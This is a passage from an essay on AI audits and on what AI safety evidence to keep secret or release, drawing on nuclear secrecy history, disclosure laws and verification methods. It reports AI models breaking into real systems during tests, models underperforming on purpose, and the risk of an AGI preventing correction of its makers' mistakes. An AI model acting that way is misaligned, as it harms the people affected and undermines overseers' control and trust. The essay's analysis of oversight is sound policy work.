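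He is right about authority, since a bank can't throw out an examiner whom the law put there. He also has a point about staffing, since the autumn assessment of a company whose research was speeding up took about half a year of one person's working time. The charge that METR is too friendly is harder to reconcile with its published statement that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

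Other fields offer clearer cases of dependence. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. Government funding also carries risks. In 2019 the Pentagon ended the contract that supported JASON, which survived because the NNSA took it over. Dependence can matter even when auditors are honest. If a company could hire two independent auditors who each clear 40% of dangerous models, and publish only the more favorable report, a published clearance would leave about a 14% chance that the model is dangerous, instead of 10%.

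Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an auditor is in an awkward position when its client might want to buy it.

Narrow scope is a less obvious problem, because an auditor can do everything well and still miss a danger that the audit doesn't cover. Outside testers used to see mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a model could do serious harm inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on things that a test of the model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it.

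Apollo now has this complaint about its own pilot. The plan in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covered training, testing and internal use. By 4 December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was saying that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo may be unable to reach a firm conclusion, but it can at least say so in public. If Apollo didn't have that right, OpenAI could have pointed to six independent evaluators on site, and readers would have assumed they had looked at everything.

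Access can also be useful before the auditor has read anything. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might not have found the fourth case if it hadn't been preparing to share transcripts with METR.

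Redaction is the hardest failure to avoid, because an auditor who could publish everything wouldn't need confidential access. Auditors have mostly responded by describing what was left out. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort to write and gives readers much better grounds for trusting the rest of the report.

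Auditors have more difficulty publishing what they learn in conversations than what they learn from documents. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic report, METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions behind its assessment, but METR could not publish the answers. Apollo may publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge, but it also lets the company withhold the kind of remark most likely to be news.

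In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the emphasis on verdicts is premature. There is no settled way yet to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to check a company against. Cotra, who helped write METR's report on a security incident at Hugging Face, would rather auditors act like scientists and publish as much evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what worked, researchers outside the industry could join the debate, and everyone could see which auditors did good work.

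The last of these benefits addresses the main weakness of a bare verdict, since readers who can see the evidence don't have to guess how often the auditor is wrong. The nuclear reviews suggest that this doesn't require full disclosure. The Drell panel never published a warhead design, but it told people what kind of explosive was in the W88 and what the explosive was next to, which was enough information for a public argument. Less public evidence supports METR's estimate that Anthropic is moving twice as fast, so an outsider who doubts it can do little but wait.

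### Who could check the classified benchmark?

None of these auditors can catch mistakes in the classified American hacking test. The NSA's director helps set the test's threshold and also applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These centers work almost entirely for the government under long-term agreements. The paper names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

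The practical case for using the centers is strong. They already have cleared staff, secure buildings and cybersecurity experience. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The extra step would take time, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

But the assessors would not be independent of the agency whose mistake they need to catch. That agency, the NSA, is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and sponsors several of the centers. Those centers would have reason to avoid embarrassing their sponsor, given what happened to JASON's contract. The government can also withhold information from its assessors, as the CIA did when it stopped sending missile estimates to RAND. If cleared assessors talked mainly to the officials they were checking, they might also stop listening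 to everyone else, a danger Ellsberg warned Kissinger about.

Much of this would be resolved if the centers reported to Congress as well as to the agencies, the arrangement that gave the Drell panel its freedom. The public would learn something only if the centers also published an unclassified summary. They could run the NSA's test on models whose hacking abilities they had already measured in other ways, and publish how many the test put on the wrong side of the threshold. That figure would not reveal the tasks or the threshold.

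## What should stay secret, and when should the rest be released?

An auditor's report only partly replaces the evidence behind it, so someone still has to decide which evidence the public may see. That decision depends on how much each piece of evidence would help an attacker or a rival, and how much it would help outsiders judge the danger.

### The case for secrecy

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can do harm. The most obvious hazard is specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a bomb. A general idea can also be enough, because a capable team that knows a fission bomb is possible can work out many of the details. Even a public fact can do damage when somebody draws attention to it. An attacker has many options and doesn't know which are worth trying, so a list of a country's worst weaknesses would help its enemies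 even if every item came from a newspaper.

Wrongly releasing something is also harder to undo than wrongly withholding it. A company that withholds a model's weights can still release them next year, but it can't take them back once they're out. When several groups hold the same secret, the least cautious one decides for all of them. Suppose ten labs have the same dangerous result, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 65%. Szilard's 1939 pact to withhold fission research failed in this way when Joliot refused to join.

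Bostrom catalogued the harms that spreading information can cause but didn't weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his catalogue isn't enough to decide how much to keep secret. The usual historical evidence for secrecy comes from 1940, when Szilard succeeded in keeping Fermi's carbon measurement unpublished. Weart thinks publishing it might have put German reactor research on the right track.

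That now looks doubtful. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculated the wartime results with modern data. Graphite in a reactor must absorb very few neutrons, and boron, a common impurity, absorbs a great many. The German graphite that Walther Bothe tested in January 1941 had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with about 1.4 in the best graphite in Fermi's first reactor. Bothe overestimated his sample's absorption by about 20%, but he was right that this graphite was impractical for a reactor.

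Another German physicist soon found the boron. By February 1942 the German army knew about it too, but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. The Americans got their pure carbon that year from an unusually pure petroleum coke found in Pennsylvania. Germany had received no American coke since January 1940 and was short of coke even for making steel. Fermi's figure could have told German scientists earlier that pure carbon would work, but they would still have had to find some.

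Szilard's decision was sensible, because he couldn't have known any of this and a few months' silence was a small sacrifice for protection against a German bomb. But the carbon measurement is poor evidence that secrecy changed the war. He also held back papers on reactor design and plutonium, and the effect of withholding those is harder to judge.

### How much time did nuclear secrecy buy?

The Soviet bomb is a better test because historians know a lot about what leaked. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees, but they passed the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured the Soviets that it wasn't an FBI trick. The Soviets copied the design for their first nuclear test.

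The historian David Holloway estimated that without this intelligence the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, instead of 1949. On that estimate, stopping the spies would have gained the United States two or three years. Michael Gordin thinks the gain might have been smaller, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything the spies sent, though he accepts that the material saved them a lot of uncertainty.

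Even a two-year difference in when the Soviet Union got the bomb could have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the bomb would deter the Americans from intervening.

Other countries may have been able to design a bomb without spies. Between 1964 and 1967 the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to weapons secrets to design one from public sources, and they produced a credible design. Making the plutonium or enriched uranium was much harder than designing the bomb, so control over factories and materials probably delayed most countries more than secrecy did.

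Secrecy seems to delay others less in AI. The best downloadable models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones, and secrecy probably accounts for only part of that gap, because closed companies also have other advantages, such as money and computing power. Keeping weights secret is more valuable, because a thief who gets them doesn't have to build the model.

### The case against

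The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy weakens the country that relies on it. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished errors", which powerful people have reasons to protect. Critics can attack a cherished error in a journal when the science is open, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight, which the more powerful person usually wins. The Atomic Energy Commission was still blaming the wind for Castle Bravo's fallout almost a year after its own task force had found that the forecast was about right.

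Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work for a few years in an emergency, before people learn to use it for their own advancement. For peacetime, he proposed small open research programmes with no connection to the secret ones. His example was cryptography, where the NSA had objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians, partly because it might show other countries that their own codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that if foreign agencies could miss what a few outsiders would find, the NSA could too. The attack on HAWK, the proposed signature standard, supports his argument. Because the design was public, researchers could find the weakness before anyone relied on it.

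Kantrowitz gave few examples, though, and some secret organisations have done excellent research for decades. The NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking codes, long before academics published it around 1990. The leading AI companies also develop their models in secret, with no obvious decline in quality. His argument is stronger for judging danger than for inventing things, because a company soon finds out if its product doesn't work, but a mistaken risk assessment may look fine until there is an accident.

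Trying to protect a secret can also confirm it. Readers of *The Progressive* in 1979 could not easily have told whether Howard Morland's account of the hydrogen bomb was right. The government then sued to stop publication, which told them that he was close. During the dispute, a researcher found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them by mistake. No evidence has emerged that Morland's article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, though such evidence would probably be secret too.

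Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, used to think openness would make an AI race more dangerous. He explains why he changed his mind in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best people at every mental task, and he expects companies to keep such a system secret for some months while they use it to build better ones. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether it was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. If they misjudged its safety, the system might stop anyone from correcting the mistake, and even a safe system would give them enormous power over everyone else.

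Kokotajlo thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will learn of a breakthrough by spying anyway. In that case, secrecy would mainly keep information from critics. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. General Groves worried that Congress would cut off the money. He later testified that his security staff had concentrated on careless talk, not disloyalty.

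Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* favours openness about safety methods and goals, but warns that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the race between AI developers. A company that learned its rival's research had doubled in speed might cut its own safety testing to catch up. This claim about rivals is the weakest part of his argument, because AI companies already announce impressive results when it suits them, so rivals hear much of this anyway. Secrecy is more useful to companies for hiding failed safeguards and unsupervised work, and learning about those gives rivals less reason to speed up.

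### Can a fact show the danger without adding to it?

Kokotajlo would let the public see what the latest systems can do and why their makers think they are safe, while keeping the model weights from terrorists. This compromise requires separating facts that help someone build or attack from facts that only show how large the danger is. For example, knowing that the United States has 3,748 nuclear warheads helps people judge the danger but doesn't help anyone make a warhead.

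Other nuclear facts did both:

- Joliot's estimate of the neutrons released by fission only showed that a chain reaction was plausible, but it helped start government research in Britain and Germany.
- In 1994 the United States gave details of a test of a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium. This warned the world about plutonium from civilian reactors, but it also told would-be bomb makers that such plutonium could work.
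- The composition of Castle Bravo's ash mattered to the fishermen's doctors and also revealed how the bomb worked.
- The number of Soviet missile tests might have calmed the fear of a missile gap, but publishing it could have exposed the radar that counted them.

The distinction works best for totals, which hide the details, and for dangers that everyone already knows are possible. A score on a hacking test now meets both conditions. Nobody can learn how to attack a computer from it, though a thief may use it to choose which model to steal. A biology result is riskier if it lists the steps where a model helped most, because attackers could use the list to decide what to ask. Facts about how much AI speeds up a company's research are quite useful to a rival company, but a terrorist could do almost nothing with them.

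Releasing test results is more complicated for AI than for the warhead stockpile, because the public can use many of the models. Someone who reads that a public model is good at a dangerous task can try it the same day. Results for internal models are safer to publish in this respect, because attackers would first have to steal the model or get access to it, but OpenAI's agreement with Transluce bans publishing those results.

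The timing of release also matters. A software flaw is much less useful to attackers once people have installed the fix, but it is still evidence of what a model can do. A test score loses its value to forecasters much faster, because a newer model soon replaces the one tested. If internal models are three to six months ahead of public ones, forecasters can learn little from a score published after six months that they couldn't learn from the public models.

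### How nuclear secrets come out

The first big release was the Smyth Report, the government's official account of the bomb project, published on 11 August 1945, only five days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials thought that a democratic public ought to know about the weapon and that the Soviets could get most of the information anyway. They also wanted thousands of former employees to know what they could discuss.

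The Smyth Report helped the Soviets more than Groves expected. It disclosed that a mixture of graphite and uranium had looked like the easiest route to a chain reaction in 1940, which Szilard had worked hard to hide. The Soviets used the report as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for thousands of new engineers. Gordin thinks Groves's critics were more right than wrong about the harm, though spies gave the Soviets much more than the report did. The government's priorities also look strange in hindsight. In the same month that the government explained a good deal about how to make a bomb, Groves denied that the bomb's radiation had killed anyone.

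Most American secrets now have a time limit. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010), classified records of permanent historical value become public after 25 years, even if nobody has reviewed them, unless an exception applies. Restricted Data has no such limit because it has separate rules under the Atomic Energy Act, as the Department of Energy's *Classification Policy, Guidance & Reports* explains.

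Other laws prevent the accidental release of Restricted Data when old files are declassified. The newest, the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025), dates from December 2025. It requires the Energy Department to check any document containing national security information for Restricted Data before releasing it. The department may not declassify files automatically where Restricted Data could be released by mistake, so someone has to read them first. However, the department has pointed out that a single decision that a fact no longer needs protection can allow many documents to be released.

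Hazel O'Leary made many such decisions as Energy Secretary. Her Openness Initiative began on 7 December 1993. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* reports that she revealed 204 secret underground nuclear tests from 1963 to 1990, 36 of which had accidentally released radioactive particles into the air. In *Openness*, her speech launching the initiative, O'Leary (1993) said the government had kept tests secret so that the Russians wouldn't monitor them. The secrecy also hid a possible hazard from Americans, though the radioactive releases apparently did no lasting damage.

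The following June she announced 119 more decisions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they covered the country's highly enriched uranium and the size of its arsenal up to 1961. *New details on nuclear weapons program bared* adds that she released information on radiation experiments on people since the 1920s.

In 1996 Caspar Weinberger, a former defence secretary, accused O'Leary of "unilateral and wholesale declassifying of vital nuclear information". Schwartz (1996) replied that the Defense Department had approved the releases.

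Congress had meanwhile set up a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan to study the secrecy system. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997) described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent and content the public can't know. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the commission wanted secrets to expire after 10 years unless an agency certified that they still needed protection, and after 30 years unless release would cause demonstrable harm. In testimony published by Unredacted, a witness who had advised the commission told Congress twenty years later that most of its recommendations had never been carried out. The government had, however, created a National Declassification Center, one of the commission's ideas.

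When release depends on officials' goodwill, it can be irregular, as it has been for the size of the US nuclear stockpile. The United States published the number from 2010 to 2018, stopped in 2019, started again in 2021, refused for the next few years and published it again in 2024. Both the Energy and Defense Departments must agree to release it. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Defense once blocked the release even though Energy had no objection.

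Despite these gaps, outsiders still estimated the total to within about 1%, but it was harder for them to see how quickly the government was dismantling old warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* reports that the government dismantled only 69 in 2023, the fewest since 1994. The group said the data implied that about 2,000 retired warheads were awaiting dismantlement, compared with its earlier estimate of 1,336. Its 2026 estimate is back down to 1,342.

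The federation also argues that American openness encourages other countries to follow. But *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain stopped publishing its operational numbers in 2021 and that France announced in early 2026 that it would stop too. Still, the federation's case for publishing at home doesn't depend on other countries following, and nobody has pointed to any harm from the American figures.

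### What AI companies must disclose

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. This is an improvement on Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, where readers could not tell which reason applied to each omission.

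Under the law, outsiders learn much less about internal models. Developers send their quarterly summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's public records law doesn't cover these summaries. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents without identifying the companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework, and it usually gives them 72 hours to report incidents rather than 15 days.

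The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a full framework and a report on each of their riskiest models. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where the public needs the summaries to assess or reduce the risks. They report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

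All three therefore give governments more information than they give the public. That may lead to better regulation, but it won't correct forecasts made outside government.

Kokotajlo's proposals would correct more forecasts. Once a company's systems passed agreed scores, it would publish its best internal results on every important measure of ability, along with its argument that the systems were safe. Its staff could criticise that argument without asking permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would also get monitored access to every model still in internal use. This is the riskiest proposal. Project Glasswing gave access to only about 50 organisations, and some unauthorised people still got in through a contractor.

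Software security researchers already release dangerous facts in stages. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that people can install the fix. The CERT Coordination Center, an older clearing house for such reports, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not there is a fix. Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each new flaw about a week after reporting it, naming the product and the deadline but giving no technical details.

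AI makes these deadlines harder to keep. A model can find flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, so enforcing a strict deadline would reveal many flaws that attackers could still use. Waiting to publish details after a fix may also protect people less, because the fix shows where the flaw was, and a good model can quickly use that to build an attack. But neither problem is a reason to delay Project Zero's first announcement. A company can immediately say how many serious flaws its model has found, even if it has to withhold the details for now.

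### Proving something without revealing it

A company can also prove that it had a result by a certain date without publishing the result. Anthropic did this for unfixed flaws that Mythos Preview had found, by publishing hashes, which are short fingerprints of a text. This method, called a cryptographic commitment, works because changing one letter of a text completely changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under a common standard such as SHA-256.

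A short result needs extra protection. If the secret is a whole-number score from 0 to 100, a reader can compute all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matches. The company therefore adds a long random string to the score before computing the fingerprint, and reveals the string when it reveals the score.

Szilard applied the same idea with a paper receipt. The receipt, in the correspondence of Joliot and Szilard, shows that the *Physical Review* had his manuscript on a chain reaction in uranium and carbon by 14 February 1940. It could prove his priority while the manuscript stayed secret. But it included the manuscript's title, so a rival who saw it would have learned which material to try.

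Commitments don't prove that a result is true or complete. A lab could commit to ten results and later reveal only the three that made it look good. To prevent this, it would have to publish a numbered list of planned tests before running them, and reveal every result by a fixed date. Labs could use the same method for forecasts. If each lab committed to its private forecast of AI progress every quarter and revealed it a year later, outsiders could measure how much better insiders' forecasts are.

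A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing someone that a secret has a certain property without revealing the secret. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston adapted the idea to arms control in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Inspectors want to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but its owner can't let them see the design.

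For example, an owner has two cups that each hold 37 marbles and wants to prove that the numbers match without revealing them. The owner secretly puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector chooses at random which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. Both contain 100, so the inspector learns that the cups matched but not how many marbles they held.

Suppose the second cup holds only 30. The owner could cheat by preparing one bucket with 63 and the other with 70, but half the time the inspector would pour the cups the other way round and count 107 and 93. A cheat has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round, 1 in 32 of passing five, and about 1 in 1,000 of passing ten.

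In the real check, a warhead known to be genuine and the object under inspection take the place of the cups. Neutrons pass through each of them to a set of detectors. The resulting pattern would normally reveal the design, so the owner loads the detectors beforehand with the opposite pattern, as with the marbles in the buckets. If the objects match, every detector ends up with the same total, apart from random variation. In computer simulations, missing material showed up clearly. Inspectors still need one warhead they know is real, which they could choose at random from a deployed missile.

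A developer could in principle do something similar with a model by committing to its weights, then proving mathematically that those weights had produced a certain score on a secret test. So far, such proofs have needed far more computing power than the test itself. They also can't show that the company tested its best model or tried hard to bring out its abilities. Nor can they rule out that the model did badly on purpose, which some AI models have done.

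### Which facts should come out first?

The table ranks possible disclosures by how much they would help forecasters compared with attackers. The ratings are rough judgements, because nobody has measured either effect.

| | Disclosure | Gain for outside forecasts | Help to attackers | When to release it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Which danger tests a company has run on each model, including internal ones | Large | Almost none | At once |
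| 2 | Total scores for its best internal model, with test conditions and doubts | Large | Small | Within a month |
| 3 | How much AI speeds up its research, and how long models work unsupervised | Large, mainly for timing | Almost none, but some help to rivals | Every quarter |
| 4 | Its private forecasts | Medium | Almost none | Commit now, reveal after a year |
| 5 | Serious incidents and failures of safeguards | Medium | Small once fixed | Within weeks of a fix |
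| 6 | Biology results for each step of making a weapon | Small, if the total is public | Large | To cleared auditors only |
| 7 | Details of unfixed flaws and working jailbreaks | Small | Very large | After a fix |
| 8 | Weights of the most dangerous models | Large | Very large and permanent | Only once defences make release safe |

Labs should release the list of tests they have run before anything else, because outsiders can't interpret a lab's silence without it. Wary outsiders who don't know which labs have tested their models give every silent lab the same estimate of danger, which is too low for those hiding a result and too high for the rest. With the list, outsiders would know which labs had results, and any lab with a fairly good one would have a reason to publish it. But a lab might avoid running a test whose result it feared, so a law would need to require a minimum set of tests.

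Scores for internal models come second because publishing them would have corrected a real forecast. When LEAP's experts forecast METR's time horizon, Anthropic was already using a model with a time horizon about twice the published record. A company worried about helping thieves or rivals could publish a range, such as a time horizon of 3 to 4 hours, which would be almost as useful to forecasters as the exact score.

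The third item, how much AI speeds up companies' research, is the hardest to classify. If Kokotajlo is right that rivals are already going as fast as they can, companies should publish these figures. If he is wrong, publishing them could make the race worse, and giving them to auditors while releasing only a rough range would be safer.
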